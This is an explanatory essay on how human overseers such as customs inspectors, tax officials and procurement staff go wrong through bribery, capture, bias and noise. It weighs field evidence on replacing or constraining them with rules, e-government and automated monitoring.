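# When the human in the loop is the main source of corruption or error

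## How overseers go wrong, and what a replacement must beat

Many public decisions take effect only after an official reviews and approves them. For example, an importer might declare a $100,000 machine at $40,000, which saves $12,000 in duty under a 20 percent tariff. The false value stands because the importer pays the customs inspector, whose job is to catch it, $840 to accept it.

Courts, tax offices, benefit agencies and purchasing departments rely on people in this way, and so do the companies and governments that want people to check what AI systems do. The shipment above is invented, but its proportions come from a real border. Sequeira (2016), in *Corruption, Trade Costs, and Gains from Tariff Liberalization*, tracked a random sample of over 1,000 shipments into Mozambique between 2007 and 2013. Before a large tariff cut in 2008, about 80 percent of the shipments involved a bribe,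 and the bribes came to only about 7 percent of the duty that the average importer saved. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, report that false values make up about two thirds of the fraud on record at Madagascar's customs. Taxscan reported that federal investigators in India have accused six customs superintendents of conspiring with clearing agents who brought in heavily undervalued household goods under an exemption for people moving home from abroad.

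### What the person is there to do

The inspector is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an automated or routine decision before it takes effect. Overseer is a broader term for anyone who checks decisions or systems on behalf of others, such as a judge, an auditor, an evaluator, or possibly an AI reviewer. We have overseers because routines fail, sometimes in ways their designers did not foresee, and a person may notice and step in.

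In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is demanding because assigning an overseer is not enough to meet it. They warn that overseers miss errors and add errors and biases of their own, and that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

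To be useful, an overseer needs some discretion, the freedom to choose among outcomes the rules allow, but a corrupt overseer can use it to extract bribes. *Corruption and Firm Behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) describes this at the ports of Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. Customs officials there can see all the papers for a shipment and order a physical inspection, which can hold the cargo for up to four days. A dishonest official can threaten to inspect any container, not just suspicious ones, and an outsider will struggle to tell this from honest use of the power because the rules permit the inspection either way. Officials can also take bribes to help shippers evade tariffs, by misstating quantities or prices or by moving goods into a category with a lower tariff. Those acts break the rules, but the officials' wide powers help conceal them. Dock workers who only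 move or guard the cargo, and sometimes never see what it is worth, have much less to offer or threaten in exchange for a bribe.

Suppose now that an inspector accepts a value that is far too low. There are several quite different reasons why that might happen:

- Bribery: the importer gave the inspector money, or some other private benefit, in exchange for the decision.
- Capture: the inspector has come to serve the party under inspection, through money, career, access or sympathy. There may be no bribe at all. The inspector may hope for a job with the importer's broker, or may simply have spent ten years having lunch with brokers.
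- Bias: the inspector's errors lean the same way across cases. One who always underestimates second-hand machinery will do it for every importer, including those he has never met.
- Noise: like cases get different answers. Two inspectors read the same papers and arrive at $70,000 and $90,000, or one inspector gives both answers on different days.

Bias and noise can occur together, but they can be measured separately. If the machine is worth $100,000, those two inspectors are $20,000 too low on average, which is the bias, and each is $10,000 away from that average, which is the noise. In thousands of dollars, the average squared error is 500, the sum of the squared bias (400) and the squared noise (100). A second opinion helps reduce noise, but it doesn't correct a bias that both inspectors share or protect against bribery if the importer can pay them both.

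Capture is harder to identify because it looks like bias in the records. The sign of capture is that the errors favour particular people, as when one broker's clients get low values and other brokers' clients do not. Overseers who check a machine's output can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept output they should question.

### Principals, agents and Klitgaard's formula

Economists treat the bribed inspector as a case of the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the treasury, gives a job to an agent, the inspector. The agent has different goals and knows more about each shipment than the principal can easily find out. The principal can still control the agent's incentives through wages, audits and punishment.

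If exposure would cost the inspector of the invented shipment $20,000, a bribe of $840 is worth taking as long as the chance that auditors notice is below 4.2 percent. Raising that chance to 10 percent wouldn't stop the bribe, because the inspector would then want about $2,000, which the importer can easily afford out of the $12,000 he stands to save. Leaving aside the importer's own fear of punishment, the deal becomes impossible only when the chance of exposure reaches 60 percent. Bribes as small as the ones Sequeira recorded are therefore a mixed sign, because officials were selling evasion cheaply but buyers could have paid much more.

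The best-known summary of this way of thinking is a formula from Robert Klitgaard's 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*:

C = M + D − A

Klitgaard's formula says that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An importer should expect to pay a bribe if he cannot avoid a particular inspector, the inspector is free to decide what to open, and nobody will check afterwards. The formula implies that the remedies are to break up the monopoly, narrow the discretion and add accountability. *Corruption and institutional design* (2017) recounts that Klitgaard later based a report advising governments and donor agencies partly on the formula. In *How to Control Over-the-Counter Corruption*, Raghunandan (2019) accepts that the remedies may work as textbooks describe when a citizen is paying a clerk for a service. Matthew Stephenson is much harsher, calling the formula "not merely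 trite, but affirmatively misleading and therefore dangerous" in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard’s Misleading “Corruption Formula”*.

The formula is more useful as a checklist than as algebra, since accountability and discretion have no common unit, but the port evidence casts doubt on its first term, monopoly. Sequeira and Djankov distinguish coercive corruption, where the official extorts a payment on top of the proper fee, from collusive corruption, where official and importer share the proceeds of evasion. Being able to go elsewhere protects people against coercion. South African firms whose goods were exposed to coercive bribes in Maputo were willing to haul them an extra 319 kilometres on average to avoid that port. But an importer who wants to evade duty will use the same freedom to find the most obliging inspector, so more competition among officials could well make evasion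 cheaper.

The formula also leaves out how much there is to gain from corruption, and reducing that gain is sometimes the cheapest way to deal with a corrupt overseer. When Mozambique removed tariffs on some South African goods, Sequeira compared those goods with others whose tariffs had not changed. The probability of a bribe fell by 30 percent and the average bribe by 20 percent, at the same border and under the same customs service. She also checked for displacement, in which a reform shifts corruption to another person or stage, and the result held up.

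Holding overseers accountable requires another overseer, who can also go wrong. The political scientist Bo Rothstein has argued that anti-corruption programmes failed partly because their designers relied on the wrong social science theory. He and others see systemic corruption as a collective action problem, in which a single official gains little by refusing bribes when nearly everyone takes them, and there may be no honest superior to set the incentives. Stephenson replied in *Three Reasons Anticorruption Academics Fail* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2021) that little in Rothstein's post was correct. Even if Stephenson is right about the theory, the practical warning is worth taking seriously, because a reform that depends on an honest superior is only as reliable as that superior.

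C stands only for corruption, so it leaves out mistakes. A closely audited inspector with no discretion and no monopoly can still misjudge the value of a machine, and a reform that removes bribes but adds mistakes may leave the public worse off.

### A human against a rule

Reformers have responded in three ways. Some would take the decision away from officials and give it to a rule, a fixed procedure that computes the decision from recorded facts, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it from data. Others would keep the officials but assign cases to them at random, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. A third group would leave officials their discretion and judge them by results, because officials have soft information, which is what they know about a case that isn't in the data a rule can use.

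An example with invented figures compares human officials with a rule. Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions and sell 50 of them, at a loss to the public of 100 each. They decide the other 950 honestly but get 10 percent wrong, at a loss of 10 each. The rule cannot be bribed, but it is cruder and gets 25 percent of cases wrong, also at a loss of 10 each. It also has a system operator, meaning whoever writes, configures, hosts or can override the software. With probability p, the operator is corrupt and rigs 100 decisions, at a loss of 100 each.

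| Who decides | Loss from corruption | Loss from honest error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 95 × 10 = 950 | 5,950 |
| Rule, honest operator | 0 | 250 × 10 = 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Rule, corrupt operator | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 250 × 10 = 2,500 | 12,500 |

The expected loss under the rule is 2,500 + 10,000p. That is below 5,950 only while p is below 0.345, or about 35 percent. (If the rigged decisions include some that the rule would have got wrong anyway, the threshold moves up by about one percentage point.)

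So a rule that makes more than two and a half times as many honest mistakes can still be the better choice, because one bribed decision does as much harm as ten honest mistakes. But this conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If officials sell 20 decisions in 1,000 instead of 50, their total loss falls to 2,980, and the rule is better only while p is below about 5 percent. If they sell 15 or fewer, the rule is worse even with an honest operator. If a corrupt operator can rig 300 decisions instead of 100, the original threshold of 35 percent falls to under 12. The averages also hide how losses vary over time. Officials in the example lose roughly the same amount every year, while the rule loses less than they do until the operator becomes corrupt, and then loses twice as much.

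The other two proposals fit into the same table. Random assignment is meant to shrink the 5,000 and leave the other numbers unchanged. Defenders of discretion mostly argue about honest error. They think soft information makes the gap between 10 percent and 25 percent wider than it looks, or that each of the rule's mistakes should count for more than 10.

Replacing the invented figures with real ones requires measuring how often officials sell decisions, how often honest officials and rules go wrong, how much each sale or mistake costs, how likely an operator is to be corrupt, and how much a corrupt one could rig. The share of bribed decisions is the best measured of these at the ports, and even there it varies a lot. Sequeira found bribes on 80 percent of shipments into Mozambique before the tariff cut, while Sequeira and Djankov found them on 53 percent of the shipments they tracked in Maputo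 and 34 percent in Durban. Some of those bribes were extorted from importers and cost the treasury no duty. The size of a bribe is also a poor guide to the public loss. When the bribe is 7 percent of the duty saved, the treasury loses about 14 dollars for each dollar the official pockets, but Sequeira and Djankov found that collusive bribes were often only 0.2 percent of the duty owed, which raises the loss to 500 dollars. Neither study counted honest mistakes, so real figures for the 10 percent and 25 percent error rates have to come from fields where someone can establish the right answer afterwards.

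How often operators are corrupt is the hardest quantity to estimate, but real cases exist. Indonesian customs sends low-risk cargo through a green channel with minimal inspection and the rest through a stricter red channel. Investigators allege that a suspect ordered changes to the system's parameters so that shipments handled by one firm, PT Blueray Cargo, would keep going through the green channel, according to The Jakarta Post's *Scandal closes in on Djaka, customs outsource gains traction* (2026). They say the firm paid 91.3 billion rupiah, roughly $5.5 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. According to the anti-corruption agency, as reported by VOI, an official had his staff draft a new rule set, and the enforcement directorate sent it to the customs information directorate to load into the inspection machine. Jawa Pos' *Eks Direktur Penindakan dan Penyidikan Bea Cukai Divonis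 9 Tahun* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Jakarta court sentenced three former enforcement officials to nine, seven and six years in prison for taking bribes and gratuities. The judgment is now final, according to CNN Indonesia's *Putusan Inkrah, KPK Segera Eksekusi 3 Eks Pejabat Bea Cukai ke Penjara* (2026).

If the investigators are right about the parameters, enforcement officials, not programmers, rigged the software. They came from the same service whose inspectors the risk system was supposed to direct. The invented example treats the bribery rate and p as separate numbers, but in a real customs service they probably rise together, so the agencies with the most to gain from a rule are also most likely to have someone willing to sell its settings.

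## The case for taking decisions away from officials: tax, benefits and monitoring

A corrupt official usually has to deal with the other party in person, or at least know who they are, and be able to make them wait. It also helps a great deal if he writes the record that an auditor will later read. Advocates of electronic government want software to remove all three conditions, and they expect that officials of ordinary honesty will then take fewer bribes.

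The usual remedy, better incentives, needs an honest superior to administer it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative that may be more powerful, which is technology that reduces an official's room to act unobserved. If it works, nobody has to catch the inspector, because he has little left to take bribes for. Electronic tendering applies the same idea to government purchasing, but the best field evidence comes from tax, benefits and pollution monitoring.

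### Removing the meeting

In Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, a small firm that files on paper takes its tax declaration to the official in charge of its account, who has to sign it before it counts. He never handles the money, which goes through a bank, and other officials decide whom to audit, but he can sell his signature. He can refuse a figure he thinks is too low, or help the firm arrive at a lower one. He also has a monthly revenue target for the firms in his portfolio, so letting one firm pay less gives him a reason to demand more from another.

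Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied the effects of filing taxes online instead of in person in Tajikistan. They followed 1,498 firms and randomly chose some to receive training and a helper who handled the registration paperwork. About 93 percent of the firms that got help went on to file online, compared with 60 percent of the others. The researchers used that gap to estimate the effect of online filing on firms that adopted it because of the help.

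Companies that filed online saved nearly five hours a month, about 40 percent of the time they would otherwise have spent on tax. On average, online filing had no clear effect on either taxes or bribes, but the results differed by risk score, the tax authority's estimate of how likely a company is to evade. Among companies with above-median scores, online filing raised the year's tax by about $3,700, roughly doubling it. Among those with below-median scores, tax fell by an estimated 40 percent, though that estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no change.

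To measure bribery without asking firms to admit to it, the researchers showed them a list of things they might have done to avoid trouble with the tax office and asked only how many they had done. Half the firms saw four legal items, and the other half saw the same four plus "made unofficial payments". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of firms that paid bribes. By this measure, online filing cut bribery among low-risk companies by 59 percentage points. It is believable that bribery fell, but not by that much, since the same method estimated that only about 14 percent of low-risk companies in the comparison group paid bribes. Bribery among high-risk companies did not clearly change.

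Okunogbe and Pouliquen think the likely evaders had been getting help from their officials and lost it when they went online, partly because electronic forms are hard to redo once submitted. The results for low-risk companies are harder to explain. Some firms complained that inspectors had demanded whatever amount would meet their target, regardless of what the firm had earned, so online filing may have freed them from extortion. But officials may also have known which firms were really trading, and used that knowledge to stop them from declaring nothing. Low-risk companies that went online became about 15 percentage points less likely to pay any tax that year, and some of this could be new evasion. The researchers suspect that online filing both reduced extortion and allowed new evasion, but they can't say how much of each.

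They also hadn't planned the split by risk score before the experiment, which raises the odds of a chance finding, although a machine-learning check also identified the score as important. A more practical problem is that online filing was voluntary, so companies could still choose to file on paper and meet officials. In the group that got help, 22 percent of high-risk companies, which had the most to hide, went back to paper within six months, against 9 percent of low-risk ones. The extra tax from high-risk companies fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the year.

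Since 2020, India's income tax department has examined most of the returns it selects for scrutiny through "faceless assessment". Software assigns each return to a team of officials who may be anywhere in the country. A national centre passes questions and answers between the officials and the taxpayer, so that neither learns who the other is. Separate units verify facts and review the draft assessment. This removes the relationship between taxpayer and official, but officials still make the decision and keep much of their discretion, so it is a milder reform than replacing them with a rule.

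The obvious drawback is that a taxpayer whose affairs don't fit the form has nobody to explain them to. In the early years of the scheme, Indian high courts set aside a string of faceless assessments because officials had finished them without giving the taxpayer a proper hearing. Hearings are still a worry as the government prepares to extend the method to the goods and services tax. *Centre plans faceless assessment under GST* (Mondal, 2026) reported that the government had not announced a timeline as of October 2026. By November the authorities had decided to start in April 2027 and cover nearly seven million taxpayers. Business Today's *GST faceless assessment from April 2027* (2026) reported that tax experts welcomed the plan but wanted transparent hearings, stronger digital infrastructure and safeguards against overlapping proceedings.

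It is much harder to tell whether faceless assessment has reduced bribery. *FM Sitharaman tells I-T Dept to ensure convenience for honest taxpayers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the income tax department disposed of 224,000 appeals in the 2026 financial year and resolved nearly 400,000 grievances, a disposal rate of 95 percent. These figures give some indication of speed, but a department can close complaints quickly whether or not its staff take bribes. A proper test would compare similar taxpayers inside and outside the system, as the Tajik experiment did.

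Pakistan is copying the idea anyway. Its revenue board planned a pilot for October 2026 and full implementation over three years to reduce harassment and the misuse of taxpayers' information, according to Pakistan Today's *FBR to launch faceless tax system in October* (2026). An algorithm will select cases by risk, a choice that individual officers used to make, according to The Express Tribune's *Taking away taxman's bias* (2026). This change may matter more than the anonymity, because an officer who can pick his targets can threaten any business with an examination, much as customs officials in Maputo could threaten any container with an inspection.

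### Removing the power to delay

An official who never meets the public can still make people pay by delaying their paperwork. India's rural jobs programme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and in the state of Bihar, village councils used to receive the wage money in advance. When a council ran out, it applied to officials in its block, the next tier up, who passed the request to the district, which released the money. Refilling an account took three months on average. Village heads estimated that programme officials extracted "taxes" worth 21 to 30 percent of spending.

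The state government first ordered districts to top up any account that fell below 100,000 rupees, but district officials kept bargaining. So in 2012 the state removed them from the payment process. Under the new system, a village official entered workers' names and the wages they were owed, and software transferred the money from the state's account without further approval.

*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this reform, run with the state in an area of 33 million people. The trial introduced it in 69 randomly chosen blocks and used 126 others for comparison. A co-author had been the department's top civil servant and helped design the reform. Spending fell by 24 percent over seven months.

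The fall could have meant less theft or less work for the poor, so the researchers surveyed 9,670 households and found no drop in employment or wages. They also checked the names of paid workers against a census. In the reformed areas, they found 5 percent fewer single-worker households that they couldn't match to it. The median wealth that programme officials declared was 14 percent lower there. Audits improved too, probably because auditors could now get workers' names before people forgot the job or moved away. In the months just after the experiment, 10 percent of audits in the reformed areas found irregularities, against 5 percent elsewhere.

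In Bihar only the village official could steal directly, and his superiors took a cut of what he stole. Removing their cut let him keep more of the money from each worker he invented, which gave him a reason to invent more. On this evidence, the greater risk of exposure outweighed the extra money, but removing the superiors without improving the audits might well have increased theft.

Workers also waited longer for their wages. Most village officials lacked the equipment or skills to enter the data themselves, so they had to travel to the block office before payments could go out. The reform took away the district's power to delay payments, but data entry became a new bottleneck. Workers did not share in the savings, which stayed with the government.

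Programme officials argued that the fall in spending and the late wages proved the reform was wrecking the programme. Their lobbying led the state to drop it after seven months, before anyone had analysed the household survey. The national ministry later used the full results to argue for a nationwide version. Banerjee and colleagues found that in districts that adopted a similar system between 2012 and 2015, spending on labour fell by 19 percent in the first year and stayed down for several years. This is the best evidence here against the common worry that officials will learn to game any new system within months.

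### Taking control of the record

Tajik firms that file taxes online still report their own turnover, and village officials in Bihar still enter the names. A more ambitious reform takes record-keeping away from people who gain by falsifying the records.

Pakistan took the choice of recipients away from elected officials in its main cash transfer, the Benazir Income Support Program, which began in 2008 by paying poor households 3,000 rupees a quarter. The government was in a hurry and had no data on who was poor, so it first gave each elected official 8,000 forms to nominate people. It then sent surveyors from door to door to record facts about each household, such as its livestock, its toilet and whether it owned a television. A formula turned the answers into a poverty score, and households below a cutoff qualified. Even most of the programme's officials didn't know the weights in the formula.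 When the scores replaced the nominations, three quarters of the original recipients lost their payments.

*Data, discretion and institutional capacity* (Haseeb and Vyborny, 2020) surveyed about 8,000 households in 36 villages and measured favouritism by comparing politicians' home villages with those of their electoral rivals. Before a formula determined who received the transfer, households in the winner's village were three times as likely to receive it as those in a rival's village, and households in the winner's village that belonged to the winner's clan were more than six times as likely. The clan's advantage disappeared under the formula.

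The politicians had used their discretion to favour other people over the poor, even where they had the soft information to tell who was poor. Haseeb and Vyborny looked at what happened in a politician's own village, where he could see for himself who owned what. The formula stopped payments there to visibly better-off households and started them for visibly poor people who said they knew him. This counts against the defence that the politicians meant well but lacked information.

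The new system cost $52 million, less than 2 percent of what the programme paid out up to 2016. Haseeb and Vyborny estimate that better targeting raised the welfare gains from the transfers by 15 percent, a benefit seven times the cost. Public approval of social assistance rose by 10 percentage points, even among wealthy households. The programme also survived two changes of government in a country where new governments tend to defund their predecessors' schemes.

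The most direct test of officials' control over the record comes from air pollution monitoring in China. City leaders had a strong career interest in meeting pollution targets. Their own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2012 the central government connected the stations to a network that transmitted readings in real time. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same, so figures from cities that had reported honestly should have stayed about the same.

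Greenstone and colleagues examined 654 stations in 123 cities around the date of each switch. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 afterwards, so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no such jump. The researchers could estimate underreporting separately for 74 cities and found clear evidence of it in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer and dirtier places. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch. Publicity about pollution grew at the same time and may explain some of that rise, but the false official numbers had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

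Once they could no longer edit the readings, some officials tampered with the instruments. In Xi'an, a man used a station's move to a new rooftop in February 2016 to get its key and memorise the password to its monitors, according to a summary of the court judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. From March to June he and a colleague repeatedly let themselves in and stuffed the samplers with cotton yarn. SHINE's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports that people interfered with the six stations in Linfen, a city in coal-rich Shanxi province, nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. A court convicted 16 people, and Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reports that the city's former head of environmental protection was among the five who went to prison.

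Other cities found ways to improve the readings without touching the equipment. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to show that after automation, air within three kilometres of a monitor became 3.2 percent cleaner than air in unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. They also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly set out special measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. People living nearby did breathe cleaner air, but the readings became a worse guide to the rest of the city.

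In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms to keep city officials away from them. The cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the firm's chance of getting such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent. They also found that reported pollution fell after the contracts, while satellite readings did not change.

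Automation still made cheating harder. Before the switch, an official in a bureau could hide a third of the pollution just by changing some numbers. In Linfen, it took nearly 100 visits to equipment in public places, and 16 people were convicted. But researchers needed satellite data that no city could alter to detect the later tricks, just as the census and the household survey had shown what was going on in Bihar. An automated record is much more trustworthy when it can be checked against a second one from a source the same officials don't control.

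### Honest claimants who fail the check

All these systems withhold something until a person's records are in order, and honest people often have missing or faulty records. In Pakistan, a woman in each selected household had to obtain a national identity card before the household could be paid. By 2014 about 600,000 households had appealed against their exclusion from the programme, and about 35 percent of them, some 210,000, were then admitted. The formula had not necessarily been wrong to exclude all of these, because the appeals process applied a looser test to households just above the cutoff.

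Hurdles like these can also bring favouritism back. Haseeb and Vyborny found signs that households in the winning politician's village but outside his clan still had some advantage after the reform. They saw no evidence that anyone had tampered with the data, and suspect that politicians were helping people to get identity cards or to appeal. Those people may well have been entitled to the money, but equally poor families in the next village had nobody to help them claim it.

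The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar have tested biometric checks in two Indian welfare programmes, with very different results. In Andhra Pradesh, workers in the rural jobs programme used biometric smart cards to collect their wages from local banks. As Banerjee and colleagues recount, workers received more money while the government spent the same, so less must have gone missing before it reached them.

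The second experiment, described in the three economists' 2020 paper *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, took place in the state of Jharkhand, among 15 million people entitled to subsidised food. Customers had to prove their identity biometrically before a ration shop would serve them. The requirement didn't reduce leakage, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an ID lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

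The fingerprint check probably failed because it addressed the wrong kind of theft. It proves only that the customer came to the shop, so a shopkeeper who gives customers less than their full ration can keep doing so.

The state later began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. This did target short measure, and leakage fell by a lot. But families also received significantly less food, since a shopkeeper who no longer has the missing grain can pass part of the cut on to his customers. The evidence on this later stage is weaker because it rests on the timing of the change rather than random assignment.

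An invented example helps in weighing these results. Suppose people make 1,000 ration claims a month, each worth 500 rupees, and 100 of them are false. A new check stops 80 of the false claims and, by mistake, 30 of the honest ones. The government's accounts show a saving of 55,000 rupees, but they don't show that 15,000 of it came from families entitled to the food. If a cheat's loss counts for nothing, the check is worth having as long as a rupee of food taken from an entitled family matters less than about 3.7 rupees in the treasury. We can't safely assume this when the family eats the ration. The same 30 families may also lose their rations every month, while the benefit is spread thinly across everyone else.

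The accounts can mislead in either direction. In Bihar, officials claimed that spending had fallen at the expense of the poor, but the household survey showed that it had not. In Jharkhand, a government that looked only at its grain stocks would have counted grain that hungry families never received as a success against corruption. Richer countries make this kind of mistake too, as Australia did with its Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A government therefore shouldn't attribute savings to reduced leakage until somebody has asked claimants what they received.

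Some exclusion is avoidable. In Jharkhand, the households that lost most from the first stage had no registered ID, and the state could have registered them before making the check compulsory. Other people will always fail the check, such as labourers whose fingerprints have worn smooth, and they need another way to collect their grain. A shopkeeper who can grant exceptions himself can also use them to record sales to people who never came. It is safer to give that power to someone who doesn't handle the grain, and to have an auditor visit some of the exempted households afterwards.

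## Automated procurement: what it takes out of officials' hands

A tax rate or a poverty cutoff applies to everyone, so once the facts are on record, software can work out most cases. Purchasing is harder to automate because an official first has to decide what the government needs, and because the cheapest bid for a road may produce a bad one. The usual reform is electronic tendering, in which buyers post notices on a public website and firms use it to download the documents and submit bids. Sometimes the software also picks the winner. Albania has given an AI "minister", Diella, the job of fighting corruption in contracting. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Contracts, Data and Investigations*, very little has been disclosed about what data Diella analyses.

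### From need to final payment

If a town needs to resurface a road and the official in charge of the purchase has a favourite contractor, he can sell that contractor an advantage at every stage.

| Stage | What the official can sell | What electronic tendering changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Requirements that only the favourite can meet | Very little, because he still writes them |
| Choice of procedure | A contract small enough to escape open bidding | Very little, because he still estimates the value |
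| Notice | Early warning for the favourite, missing documents for rivals | Most of this goes, because anyone can find the notice |
| Bidding | A look at rivals' prices, or a "lost" bid | Most of this goes, if the system seals the bids |
| Scoring | Disqualified rivals, generous marks for quality | Software can rank prices, but people still judge competence and quality |
| Award | A delay or a cancelled tender if the wrong firm wins | He leaves a record, but can often still do it |
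| Changes and payment | Extra work, higher prices, payment for work nobody did | Usually nothing |

Portals help most with publishing notices and collecting bids, where the old abuses were crude. When contractors bid online, officials have no paper bids to tamper with. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) notes that contractors who bid on paper for rural roads in India reported physical intimidation and claimed that officials altered or lost bids.

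The scoring stage is more difficult. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues examined a random sample of 188 road contracts that the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh awarded on paper between 2001 and 2005. Of these, 155 attracted only one bidder. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified all but one firm on technical grounds. They never disqualified some bidders and left two or more in the running, which is hard to explain if they were judging competence. India's electronic systems hide contractors' names and prices from officials until the technical review is over. This makes favouritism harder, though a contractor can still phone the official to say which bid is his.

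Hiding bidders' names doesn't help if only one firm can meet the requirements. In Santa Maria Capua Vetere, a town in southern Italy, officials wrote calls for tender on the advice of favoured firms and awarded points for things those firms could offer, such as a specific brand of machinery. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the convictions in 2007, according to *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020). Software that published the tenders on time and added up the points correctly would not have removed this favouritism. A ban on naming brands would also restrict honest buyers, who may want a machine that the town's mechanics already know how to repair.

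Later amendments can undo a fair auction. If an honest firm bids 100 to build a road, a favoured firm can bid 90, knowing that the official will approve 20 of unnecessary extra work. The software correctly gives the favoured firm the contract, and the town pays 110. Bidders seem to anticipate amendments even without a bribe. De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl found, in *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement*, that when the Czech Republic made it easier to renegotiate contracts, winning bids fell but final prices didn't change. On completed Indian road projects, Lewis-Faupel and colleagues put the average payment about 46 percent above the average contract value. That figure is rough, because they had payment data for far fewer projects than they had contract values for, but it suggests that a lot can be added to the price after the auction.

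An official can also certify work that nobody did, and a fair auction doesn't prevent that. Investigations in the Philippines have raised allegations of hundreds of "ghost" flood-control projects, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

Collusion among bidders may not involve an official. The firms agree in advance who will win, and the others stay away or bid too high. Statistics can help detect this. Tóth (2023) found that Hungarian contracts linked to cartel cases were significantly less likely than others to attract more than three bids. But honest firms also stay away from small or remote jobs, so a shortage of bids is only a reason to look closer. Publishing every bid can help a cartel, because its members can check whether anyone broke the agreement.

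### Better roads at the same price

India and Indonesia introduced electronic procurement in some places before others, which let Lewis-Faupel and colleagues compare it with the method it replaced. In India, they studied a national rural road programme from 2000 to 2009, during which nine of 27 states and territories switched. In Indonesia, they studied the Ministry of Public Works from 2004 to 2008, as the system spread from Jakarta to 33 provincial offices. Their data cover more than 20,000 Indian contracts and 14,000 Indonesian tenders.

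The study compared how results changed in places that switched with how they changed over the same years in places that had not. This assumes that, without the switch, results in both groups would have followed parallel trends. Early trends in contract values did not predict which places switched first, which gives that assumption some support. But governments chose the order, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give.

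The Indonesian comparison is useful because provinces that still bought on paper already posted all the bids and winners online afterwards. Any difference therefore came from running the process electronically, not from publishing the results. The reform was partial, since firms still had to submit their final bids on paper.

In India, the quality of completed roads improved. Retired engineers from other states inspected a random selection of roads. Before the switch, they rated about 83 percent of completed roads satisfactory at the first inspection, and electronic procurement raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It made no clear difference to roads still under construction, or to delays. In Indonesia, where quality was not measured directly, about 95 percent of construction projects had finished late before the switch. That share fell by 16 points, though this estimate is less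 precise than the Indian one.

Between half and four fifths of the improvement in the quality of Indian roads came from better contractors winning the work. The share of contracts going to a firm from the same district fell by 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. The number of bids per contract did not rise in either country, even though more than twice as many firms in Indonesia registered an interest in construction projects.

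Prices didn't clearly fall. In India, the researchers could rule out a saving of more than 2.7 percent on contract values. The Indonesian data are less precise and are consistent with a saving of up to 14 percent on construction. A portal that lets in better firms from further away may get the government a better road for the same money. Firms also had little reason to cut prices, since they faced no more rival bids than before.

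The effect on corruption is less clear. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues did not measure bribes, and firms' own accounts of them are unreliable. In one Indonesian survey they cite, 38 percent of firms seeking government contracts said that firms like theirs made informal payments or gave gifts to get them. In another, 93 percent thought their firm had at some point bribed procurement officials. The Indian road programme also set its specifications nationally, so local officials had little chance to tailor them, and a portal might achieve less where officials write their own.

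### Prozorro and ALICE

Ukraine's system opens much more of the process to the public. After the Maidan uprising of 2014, activists and data experts created Prozorro, an open-source procurement platform (Niewiadomska, 2025, *The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy*). In a standard auction, firms submit opening prices and can then undercut each other in three online rounds. Anyone can download the procurement plans, tender documents, evaluations, contracts and appeals, according to *Ukraine strengthens the principles of transparency in public procurement*, the Ukrainian corruption prevention agency's (NACP) account of an OECD review. The public data also cover amendments, so outsiders can see whether a cheap contract later became expensive.

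Competitive procedures covered nearly 78 percent of contract value in 2025, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025*, but only 39 percent of competitive purchases drew two or more bids. The rest had no competing bids, and three rounds of bidding can't lower the price if there is only one bidder. Buyers ran 45 percent of competitive purchases through Prozorro Market, an electronic catalogue. A catalogue probably makes it harder to tailor requirements for standard goods such as printer paper, but it can't do much for custom projects such as bridges.

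Construction is still a weak point. Transparency International Ukraine and the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) warned in July that Ukraine lacks a unified approach to determining the cost of materials and verifying prices, which makes overpricing easier. Later that year, analysts at DOZORRO, a monitoring project run by Transparency International Ukraine, were still finding signs of inflated prices for building materials in buyers' cost estimates. If the buyer's estimate is too high, a lone bidder can match it and still appear to offer good value. But the analysts could spot the problem because the documents were public, and this public access may turn out to be more valuable than the auctions.

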